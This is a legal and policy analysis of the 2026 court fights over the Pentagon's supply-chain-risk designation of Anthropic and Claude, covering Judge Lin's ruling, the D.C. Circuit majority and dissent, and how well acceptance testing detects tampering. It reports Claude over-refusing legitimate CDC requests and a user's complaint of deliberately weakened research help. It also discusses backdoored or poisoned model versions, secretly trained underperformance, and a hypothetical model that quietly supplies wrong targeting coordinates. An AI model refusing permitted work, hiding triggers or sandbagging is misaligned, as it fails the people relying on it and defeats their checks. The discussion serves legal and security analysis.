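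The danger Congress saw in TikTok also depended on a series of events. China would have to demand the data, ByteDance would have to obtain it and hand it over, and Chinese intelligence would have to use it against Americans. Under *Clapper*'s standard, that harm was not certainly impending. TikTok itself had standing to challenge the ban because it would begin on a fixed date and expose TikTok's business partners to enormous fines.

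Defenders of the difference usually say that courts and legislatures have different jobs. The Constitution lets federal courts decide only real disputes between particular parties, and if any reasonable fear were enough to sue, judges would end up supervising every policy that people reasonably feared. Part of Congress's job is to prevent harm before anyone can identify the victims. Suppose China would misuse the data of one in every 10,000 of TikTok's 170 million American users. Congress could expect 17,000 victims and act to protect them, but each user would face a risk of only 0.01 percent, and none could show in advance that they would be a victim. Legislators also have access to intelligence reports, and voters can remove them if they judge badly.

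Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Clapper*, objected that the future is never certain and that courts had often heard cases about harms that were only reasonably likely. The majority conceded in a footnote that a "substantial risk" of harm had sometimes been enough. Secrecy made the standard even harder to meet, because the plaintiffs could not find out whom the government was watching. Less than four months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the government was using the law the plaintiffs had challenged, but did not show that it had intercepted their communications.

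The plaintiffs in *Clapper* were kept out of court because they could not learn what the government kept secret. In the TikTok case, the government's own lack of information did not count against it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the government might lack evidence of manipulation in the United States simply because TikTok is hard to monitor. Uncertainty therefore helped the government both as a defendant and as a regulator.

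Congress and the courts have different jobs, so Congress may act on a forecast that would not get a private person into court. That doesn't settle how closely judges should examine the forecast when someone with a real injury, such as TikTok, sues. The case for deferring to officials then depends on whether they know more than the court can learn. They probably do about China's intentions, but they have much less of an advantage in judging whether a reviewer can catch a bad update, because both sides can call engineers to testify and a court can order a test.

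## Claude on US military systems: the technical record and the California ruling

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 without first letting the company explain how Claude ran on military systems. Anthropic later explained this in written testimony to Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and the government then stopped defending its main technical claim. Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Her ruling covers both ways a vendor might harm a customer that holds its own copy of a model: interfering with the installed version, or hiding a flaw in the next one.

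### The contract terms and the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In its complaint, Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the only frontier AI model on the Department's classified systems.

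Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was looser than its public one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Department began discussing a new deployment on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

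Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department. Amodei thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

At the meeting on February 24, Secretary Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's head of policy said Hegseth did not suggest at the meeting that Claude was unsafe, insecure or open to compromise, and the government did not dispute that account.

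Amodei refused publicly on February 26, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. Eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, issued orders to stop using it, most of them within hours. About an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

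No statute supported that last measure, as the government later conceded. Anthropic replied at the time that a designation could affect only the use of Claude in Department contracts. Hegseth's formal letter, which Anthropic received on March 4, was much narrower. Amodei told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of contracts with the Department.

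### What the law requires

Hegseth's letter cited section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. Congress wrote the provision in 2010 because it feared that suppliers could introduce counterfeit parts or malicious code into military networks.

Under the statute, a supply chain risk exists if an adversary might sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on it, disrupt it or make it work less well. Because the definition concerns a risk, the Secretary doesn't have to prove that sabotage has occurred. But there has to be an adversary who is likely to do something hostile, so an honest mistake like the faults in Claude Code would not qualify.

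A designation bypasses the usual procedure for barring a contractor, so Congress required other safeguards. The Secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also tell the relevant congressional committees which measures he considered and why they would not work. The Department's regulations also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk.

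### Michael's four-page memorandum

Michael wrote the government's four-page risk analysis on Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Lin found no other analysis behind the designation.

Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt that the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

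He based the charge of hostility on Anthropic's conduct during the negotiations. The company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, taken the dispute to the press, sought an "approval role" in operational decisions, and questioned Claude's use during an active military operation.

Michael explained the "approval role" in a later declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a meeting in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. That would be a good reason to reject the contract, since a commander can't wait for a supplier's approval. But the demand he described was made openly in negotiations, and it gave Anthropic no way to stop Claude if the Department didn't call.

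The questioning came from one Anthropic executive, who raised the operation with one of the Department's software suppliers. The government said the details were too sensitive to publish. Before the designation, Amodei had assured the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

### The Ramasamy declaration

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave most of the technical evidence in a sworn declaration. The table compares his account with Michael's claims.

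| Michael's claim | Ramasamy's evidence | The government's response in court |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | The company cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model | Offered no contrary evidence |
| Claude could drift as Anthropic adds data | A deployed model is static, and only a whole new model can replace it | Offered no contrary evidence |
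| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Department and cloud providers test each model before the Department approves it | Cited the tests in its own brief, but argued that a future version could be "poisoned" |
| Anthropic wanted a veto over operations | The usage policy is a contract term that the company cannot enforce technically, and it cannot see the Department's prompts | Pointed to the December request for calls |

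Ramasamy also said that public Claude has safeguards that can intervene during a conversation, while Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything. Anthropic can't read the scores. The company therefore had no live filter on military systems that it could tighten. To add a restriction that the Department had not agreed to, Anthropic would have to build the restriction into a model before delivery.

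Both sides asked Lin for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case on written evidence because the important facts are not in dispute. A fact can count as undisputed simply because the other side has offered no evidence against it, as with Lin's findings on access to installed models. Those findings rest on declarations by Ramasamy and Anthropic's chief science officer, not on an inspection by an independent expert.

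The government's silence is still good evidence on that point, because its own staff and contractors ran the machines and could have found a remote connection if there was one. The Department was also auditing its Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, and it did not contest that the Department decides when to install a new version.

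It is much less certain that the Department's tests would expose a hidden flaw. Testers give each new model prompts that imitate its intended uses, then compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that this testing was good enough, but its silence is weaker evidence here because the Department would not know about a flaw that its tests had missed.

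### From remote interference to a "poisoned" successor

In its first brief, filed on March 17, the government warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during an operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. In a declaration dated the same day, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off.

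A week later, he submitted a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were describing the threat as "model poisoning". They wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

Lin treated the change as a sign that the stated reasons were not the real ones. That conclusion is reasonable for remote interference, the main danger in Michael's memorandum, because the government dropped that argument as soon as Anthropic answered it. But the argument about future versions predated the change. Michael had also warned of an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" in new models, and the March 17 brief mentioned changes made before an operation as well as during one.

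The later argument is also more consistent with the six-month phase-out. Keeping Claude for six months would have been reckless if Anthropic could switch it off in battle. If only the next version was dangerous, the Department could safely keep using the copy it had tested and refuse any replacement. But in that case there was no emergency, and Lin concluded that the Department had time to hear from Anthropic before designating it.

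The government made its case most fully at a hearing on July 30, which Parloff (2026) covered in a running account, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. James Harlow, for the Justice Department, compared Claude with a rifle. He argued that the military can take a rifle apart and check that the manufacturer built it to specification, but nobody can do that with a frontier AI model. He added that the Department of War regularly needs new models, and each one gives the vendor another opportunity to slip in a guardrail that reflects its "corporate moral judgment".

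Lin asked whether drones were any different, since each shipment could contain software that made them self-destruct. Harlow correctly answered that AI models were far more opaque than even traditional software. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights and list everything it will do. With traditional software, an engineer who has the source code can at least look for an instruction to self-destruct, although the SolarWinds attack shows that reading the code isn't always enough.

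Harlow's example of an obstructive guardrail came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some legitimate requests in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. There was no sign that the agency suspected malice. The incident shows that a vendor's safety restrictions can interfere with government work, but not that Anthropic would hide such a restriction.

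### Lin's answer

On March 26, Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) temporarily stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's and Hegseth's measures. She rejected as "Orwellian" the idea that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026). The order left the Department free to stop using Claude, but Michael called it a "disgrace" and said it would interfere with Hegseth's ability to choose the military's partners. Harlow told Lin in July that the Department would finish removing Claude by September 30.

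In her August ruling, Lin accepted that a vendor could tamper with a future version. But she objected that many companies supplying the Department's information technology could also introduce unwanted functions in an update without detection. This ability therefore could not explain why the Department had singled out Anthropic. She found that Anthropic was unique only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal of the Department's terms.

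The judge held that the government needed an "articulable basis" for treating a supplier as a likely saboteur, meaning a specific reason that it could state and a court could examine. That standard is far lower than proof. An executive's threat to corrupt a model, or unexplained code in an earlier delivery, might have met it. In Kaspersky's case, officials could point to the company's reported ties to Russian intelligence and to laws that could compel it to help. The evidence against Anthropic was a contract dispute, the company's statements to the press and a question one executive had asked.

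Lin also read the definition in section 3252 as covering only covert acts, so Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms fell outside it. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, had argued that a real saboteur would never pick a public fight over usage restrictions. A saboteur would promise anything to keep its access. This is a good answer to the idea that Anthropic planned sabotage all along, but the government feared the company might turn to sabotage after failing to get its way. Lin thought sabotage would be a surprising end to months of cordial negotiations, and she found nothing to support the government's prediction even when giving the Department the greatest possible deference.

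### The missing analysis and the wrong official

Hegseth had declared in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but Lin found no evidence that anyone had considered one. Hegseth told lawmakers that his decision was "based in part on a risk analysis", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. His six identical notices to congressional committees did not discuss the alternatives, although the law required them to.

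The Department had some obvious alternatives. It could have kept the version it had tested and refused replacements, or tested new versions more thoroughly. It could also have used its ordinary purchasing powers to stop buying Claude, with the help Amodei had offered. The government argued in court that those powers would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor. But Michael had not raised this problem in his memorandum, and Lin pointed to existing rules that restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

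The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. The regulations give the task to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over AI assessments after a reorganisation, but he did not show that the Department had changed the regulations.

The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic could have corrected officials' belief that it had remote access if they had shown the company their reasoning first. She found that the lack of notice also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Her finding about notice is the most practical part of the ruling for update security, since officials can ask a vendor how its product works and check the answer on their own machines before acting.

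### Pretext and retaliation

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by acting to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric when they announced the measures, and Michael had listed its behaviour "through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The Department had recorded no supply chain concerns about Anthropic before March 2. The scope of the measures also pointed to punishment, since a fear of sabotaged military systems could not explain a permanent ban at agencies with no national security work.

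Some of the officials' other actions were hard to reconcile with the danger they described. On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The government's lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the Department's contractual rights. If so, a contract would not have removed the danger. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new Mythos model.

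Lin also relied on Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. This is weaker evidence, because a supplier can be both essential and dangerous, and a customer that depends heavily on a supplier has more to lose if that supplier turns hostile.

In another account of the officials' motives, Semafor reported that a leaked memo, in which Amodei criticised Trump and the rival company OpenAI, had enraged the administration and spurred it to carry out its threat. The leak may have made officials more hostile, but it can't explain the designation, because Hegseth's determination was dated March 3 and the memo appeared in the press on March 4.

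Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside. She rejected its separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she again left the Department free to choose another AI vendor.

### What the tests leave to trust

The government could have made a stronger argument about testing. Lin noted that it had offered no evidence that the Department's tests were inadequate. Published research could have provided some, including the backdoor experiments by Hubinger's team at Anthropic itself. Lin had to decide on the evidence she was given, which made the tests look more reliable than they are.

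Tests would catch some hidden changes more easily than others. Suppose Anthropic secretly trained Claude to refuse 5 percent of requests about autonomous weapons. The Department knows that this subject is one of the company's red lines, so it could test for refusals. A hundred prompts would have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994). The crude, moralising guardrail that Harlow described is therefore among the easier changes to find.

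A small, hidden decline in the model's performance would be harder to detect. If the old version got 90 percent of test questions right and the new one 85 percent, the Department would need about 700 questions for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the decline at the usual significance level. It would also need to know the right answers. More tests of this kind would hardly help detect a change in behavior that appears only in response to a secret trigger.

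When testing cannot rule out tampering, a customer has to consider who made the model and why they might tamper with it. Trust is then a legitimate factor in choosing a supplier, and a defence ministry shouldn't have to wait for sabotage before it changes to another. A company with strong moral objections to some of its customer's work also has a motive for tampering that an indifferent company lacks.

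The best public evidence for this view is Fable 5's hidden safeguards, but it appeared in June 2026, too late to justify the designation. Anthropic did not aim the safeguards at the military and soon stopped hiding them, but it had been willing to weaken some customers' answers without notice. Lin did not discuss the episode in her ruling, but it is a more specific reason for concern than anything in Michael's memorandum.

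Sabotaging a military operation would still be much harder. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, so it would have to choose in advance what would trigger the sabotage, and it might never learn whether it had worked. If the sabotage were discovered, it would probably ruin Anthropic's government business. The company estimated that the designation and the related bans alone could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

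Distrust of Anthropic is also a less useful guide for the Department than it seems, because the same tests would miss the same flaws in a competitor's model. The Department can learn little about what is in a model's weights from a vendor's contractual promise to allow "all lawful uses." If the problem is that models are opaque, the Department needs stronger checks on every supplier, including the one that replaces Anthropic.

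Michael raised an objection closer to an ordinary customer's on a March podcast quoted by Semafor. He worried that Anthropic's culture and its written principles for Claude had given the model a "policy bias", and said he did not want Lockheed Martin using it to design weapons, though he had no objection to Boeing using it for commercial jets. A buyer may reasonably prefer a model with different values, and Lin's ruling doesn't prevent the Department from acting on that preference. But section 3252 requires a risk that an adversary will subvert the system, not just a known bias.

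### The appeals

The government appealed the March injunction on April 2 (Axios, *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling*, 2026) but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend it. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the parallel case.

The government would have to appeal the August judgment separately. Lin refused its request for a seven-day delay of the permanent injunction because the government had complied with the temporary one for five months without identifying any harm. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the case as closed on August 27, which doesn't rule out an appeal, but none had been publicly reported by early December. Anthropic's victory did not end the dispute, because Hegseth had also designated the company under a separate 2018 law, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation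 on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

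## The appeals court ruling on future versions of Claude

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Department's supply chain by two votes to one. Judge Lin had found no evidence that Anthropic might sabotage a later version of Claude, but the government did not need such evidence under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

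The law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which Congress passed the year after the government ordered Kaspersky's software off its computers. The relevant part, section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, lets the head of an agency refuse contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier, if the supplier's information technology poses a risk to national security. Only the D.C. Circuit can review such a decision, so Anthropic had to challenge Hegseth's determination of March 3 in two courts at once.

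### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Both laws define a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will interfere with a product to affect how it works. The definitions share much of their wording but are not identical.

| Part of the definition | Section 3252 (California case) | Section 4713 (D.C. Circuit case) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate |
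| With what aim | to surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade | to surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate |
| Which products | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |

The changes from "adversary" to "any person" and from "subvert" to "manipulate" decided the case. An adversary is by definition hostile, and it is hard to subvert a system innocently. But an honest company counts as a person, and it can manipulate its own product in at least one ordinary sense of the word.

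Congress wrote the older definition after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Department's classified networks, according to a Lawfare article. The article calls the definition's terms "espionage verbs". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that definition. The two rulings therefore don't contradict each other on the meaning of either law, though they differ on free speech and on how much the lack of notice mattered.

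### The question in April

Anthropic had first asked the court to suspend the exclusion until the case was over. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused because it did not want judges managing how the Department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". It agreed to hear the case quickly and told both sides to address whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

Anthropic said it had no back door or kill switch that would let it affect its models after delivery. It obviously could affect them before delivery, since it trains them. At the May 19 hearing, Judges Katsas and Rao already seemed more interested in this influence before delivery. They suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be reason enough for the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk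 Label* (2026).

### The majority's argument

Katsas's reasoning on the statute has four steps:

1. To "manipulate" something is to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" is to decline to grant or allow. The majority took both in these neutral senses, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains.
2. Neither word requires a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".
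3. Anthropic controls what Claude will and won't do by training restrictions into it. A restriction that stops the Department from using Claude for a task denies it that use.
4. Anthropic trains every new version, and the Department needs new versions. The risk therefore remains even if the company can't touch a copy it has already delivered.

For the third step, the D.C. Circuit relied largely on Anthropic's description of its work. The company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei had written that this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic regarded this as a safety measure, but the court also treated it as evidence that the vendor, not the customer, decides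 how Claude behaves.

Katsas added that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over a military operation had left the Department unsure "whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the operation took place on January 3 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic had raised its concerns with Palantir, a military software supplier. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

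In the fourth step, the majority addressed the lack of a kill switch. Katsas wrote that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He was right that a model soon becomes outdated if it isn't updated. This is a real drawback of depending on one vendor, though it is closer to the harm of a withdrawal than to sabotage.

The link between the third and fourth steps is weaker. The restrictions that Anthropic refused to give up were contract terms, and on the evidence before Lin, it could not enforce them technically. The link depends on a prediction that Anthropic would train the same limits into a later Claude. This is plausible because Anthropic already trains its values into its models, but the refusals that the government described to Lin came from a civilian agency.

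Katsas's definition of manipulation also covers every developer of a leading AI model, because each one trains its model to refuse some requests and so could deny some use to an agency. The definition therefore can't help an official tell a dangerous vendor from a safe one. Officials have to make that distinction using the other conditions in section 4713, which require the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available.

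### How closely the court checked the Secretary

The majority held that courts owe the Department "more deference" on national security assessments, according to CCIA. It also found that weighing the risks of a new technology was Secretary Hegseth's job.

In the TikTok case, judges deferred to the government's prediction of what China would do with Americans' data, which nobody could prove. Katsas had to rely much less on prediction, because Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into Claude and said it would continue to do so. The appeals court deferred to the government mainly on how much this mattered and whether it justified cutting the company off altogether.

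A court reviewing an official's decision normally considers only the reasons the official gave at the time. That rule might have weakened the government's case, because its lawyers in California had dropped the memorandum's claim about remote interference. But Michael had also cited the company's power to "alter system guardrails and model weights", and the company does have that power over future versions. The majority could therefore uphold the exclusion without relying on the claim about remote interference.

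In doing so, the court replaced the memorandum's grave but undemonstrated danger with a lesser, undisputed one, which gave the ruling a firmer factual basis. The ruling also left Anthropic with a label that most people would take to mean possible sabotage, even though the label rested on conduct that the company advertises.

**Less intrusive measures.** The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for "making a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of a closer inquiry. As Katsas described it, that inquiry would have examined every possible use of Claude by each of the Department's main contractors. It would be slow, but it is also the most burdensome alternative to compare with a complete ban. The Department could have barred Claude from weapons and intelligence work and let contractors keep using it to write routine software. If delay and expense are enough to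 reject an alternative, an official can reject nearly all of them, because a complete ban is usually the simplest measure to administer.

Section 4713 requires an agency to warn the supplier and hear its response before excluding it, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth claimed urgency. Two days after Anthropic received his letter, the Department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days.

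According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that any error was harmless, so it didn't have to decide whether the urgency was genuine. The Department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his mind. Because Anthropic had already made its case and lost, it could not show that an earlier chance to do so would have helped. The court also rejected the constitutional due process claim, because the need for speed allowed the hearing to come afterwards.

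Lin had valued notice because it would have given Anthropic a chance to correct the officials' mistake about remote access. Under Katsas's reading of section 4713, correcting it would have changed nothing, since training alone was enough to create the risk. Notice could still have helped, because a company has a better chance of persuading an official before he publicly announces his decision.

To prove that the government retaliated against its speech, Anthropic had to show that the speech was protected, that the government took serious action against the company, and that the speech caused the action. Katsas agreed with Anthropic on the first two points. He rejected the third because of the order of events, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding,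 yet the Department gave it a large contract in July 2025. In January 2026, Amodei published a long article calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Department kept negotiating. It acted only when the company refused the "all lawful uses" clause.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's general views on AI safety were not the cause. It is weaker evidence of why the Department chose this particular response. A customer whose supplier rejects an essential term can buy from someone else. Hegseth's post announcing the measures also attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Katsas thought the post was mainly about the contract. Lin, who was also judging the government-wide ban and the attempted boycott by military contractors, saw a campaign to punish a critic. The majority was reviewing only the exclusion under section 4713, which was easier to explain as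 a business decision with a security reason.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed with the majority's first step. She thought it had read "manipulate" as if the word stood alone, when Congress had put it at the end of a list.

Lawyers often interpret a general word by the words around it. If a sign at a park forbids "knives, guns and other dangerous items", few people would think it covered skateboards, even though they can be dangerous. In section 4713, the words before "otherwise manipulate" include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson concluded that Congress meant manipulation of the same kind, "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". This also fits ordinary usage, since people who complain of being manipulated don't usually mean that someone openly refused them.

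She found support in the law's history, which pointed to a concern with "nefarious actors". Kevin Frazier similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority used a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had left its own explanation. Anthropic had likewise told the court that the law was a defence against hostile states and other bad actors, and that Anthropic was an American company with no ties to either.

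The list does give the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, which suggests that it chose not to require malice for the others. "Extract data" also fits Henderson's pattern poorly, because many companies collect data from their products openly and for harmless reasons. And in 2018 Congress could have copied "adversary" and "subvert" from the older definition, but it wrote something broader.

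But the law can be broader than the earlier one without being as broad as Katsas made it. Congress may have written "any person" simply to cover criminals, rogue employees and companies that a foreign government could compel, none of whom is easily called an adversary. If "manipulate" meant only skilful control, Congress would also have had little reason to list sabotage and malicious functions before it, since a saboteur controls the product too. The case is close on the wording alone, because Henderson's reading better explains why Congress grouped these verbs, while Katsas's better explains why it departed from the earlier law.

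The dissenting judge wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Department thinks unreasonable presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She argued that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or face the same designation. She did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Because she would have struck down the exclusion on this ground, she did not decide the free speech claim.

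### An open refusal and a hidden failure

Suppose Anthropic delivers a new version of Claude, and an officer asks it to choose targets for drones that will fire without human approval. One version might openly refuse. Another might agree and produce a convincing plan, but with a small error in the coordinates that Anthropic trained it to insert so that the drones miss.

| Reading | Claude refuses openly | Claude secretly gives bad coordinates |
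|---|---|---|
| Katsas, section 4713 | Supply chain risk | Supply chain risk |
| Henderson, section 4713 | Not a supply chain risk | Supply chain risk |
| Lin, section 3252 | Not a supply chain risk | Supply chain risk, if an adversary is likely to do it |

Everyone agrees about the bad coordinates but not about the refusal, where Katsas's view has some practical sense. An officer who gets an unexpected refusal in the middle of a battle has lost the tool when it is needed, and the vendor's honesty does little to help. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's case that a vendor that can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The institute submitted the only outside brief supporting the government, while fifteen supported Anthropic, from groups that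 included former military leaders, civil liberties organisations, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google.

Acceptance testing would almost certainly reveal a general refusal, and the Department could then reject that version or keep another company's model for the task. The same tests could easily miss bad coordinates that appear only under rare conditions. Katsas's reading therefore makes exclusion easier to justify for refusals, the fault that a customer can more easily guard against by other means. Henderson's reading reserves exclusion for cases in which testing fails and the government has to judge the vendor's intentions.

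Her distinction between honest and deceptive conduct can be hard to apply. In November 2026, Pietro Schirano, a developer and former Anthropic contractor, complained that Claude would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when he used it for machine-learning research. According to *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026), a company spokesman replied that Anthropic does not degrade such answers when it serves the model, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. One of these skills was writing kernels, the low-level code that runs calculations on AI chips.

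A complaint of this kind doesn't establish that Claude sabotaged anyone's research, but the vendor confirmed in its reply that it had trained a new version to be worse at a chosen subject. The government had described this mechanism to both courts, though for a different purpose and a different customer. A model weakened in this way may do the job badly instead of refusing, and the user can't tell whether the cause is policy, malice or an ordinary limit of the technology.

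Katsas's reading would clearly cover such a limit if an agency needed the missing skill. Under Henderson's reading, much would depend on what the vendor had told customers before they relied on the model. A vendor that lists the skills it has removed is openly enforcing a restriction, while one that lets customers find out from failed projects is closer to deceiving them, even if it intended no harm.

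### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Vendors sometimes act on moral objections to a military customer. In August 2025, the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft's terms forbid using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, a year before the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. He said that a review of the company's business records, which did not involve reading the customer's data, had supported parts of the report.

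Microsoft's decision showed that an American technology company would cut off an allied military over surveillance, a reason close to one of Anthropic's two red lines. Microsoft could switch off the services because it ran them, a power Anthropic lacked over the Pentagon's installed copies of Claude.

But Microsoft publicly announced what it had done and why. It ended only certain services and kept others, including its cybersecurity work for Israel. Nobody has accused it of corrupting the unit's data or secretly making its AI models less accurate. The episode is evidence that a vendor may withdraw a service for ethical reasons, but not that one would secretly sabotage a customer.

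If the customer had been an American agency, Katsas's definition would seem to fit, because Microsoft controlled how its product operated and declined to allow a use of it. Henderson would probably say that Microsoft was enforcing a contract upfront. Both judges could agree that an agency should not depend on a single cloud company for work that the company's terms prohibit. They disagree about whether the agency may also declare the company a security risk for enforcing those terms.

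### Reactions and the petition for rehearing

Technology companies disliked the ruling. CCIA, an industry trade association, argued that the court had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. The association has an interest in its members' freedom to set their own terms, but its concern also applies outside AI. Many software licences restrict how customers may use the product, and many programs enforce those limits automatically.

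Lawyers who advise contractors have given more immediate warnings. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that companies may become more careful about making a dispute with the Department public. That would be an odd result for security, because a supplier that argues in public at least tells its customer where it stands. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The exclusion doesn't cover a contractor's private work, but some firms may find it cheaper to drop Claude than to prove that they use it only for that work.

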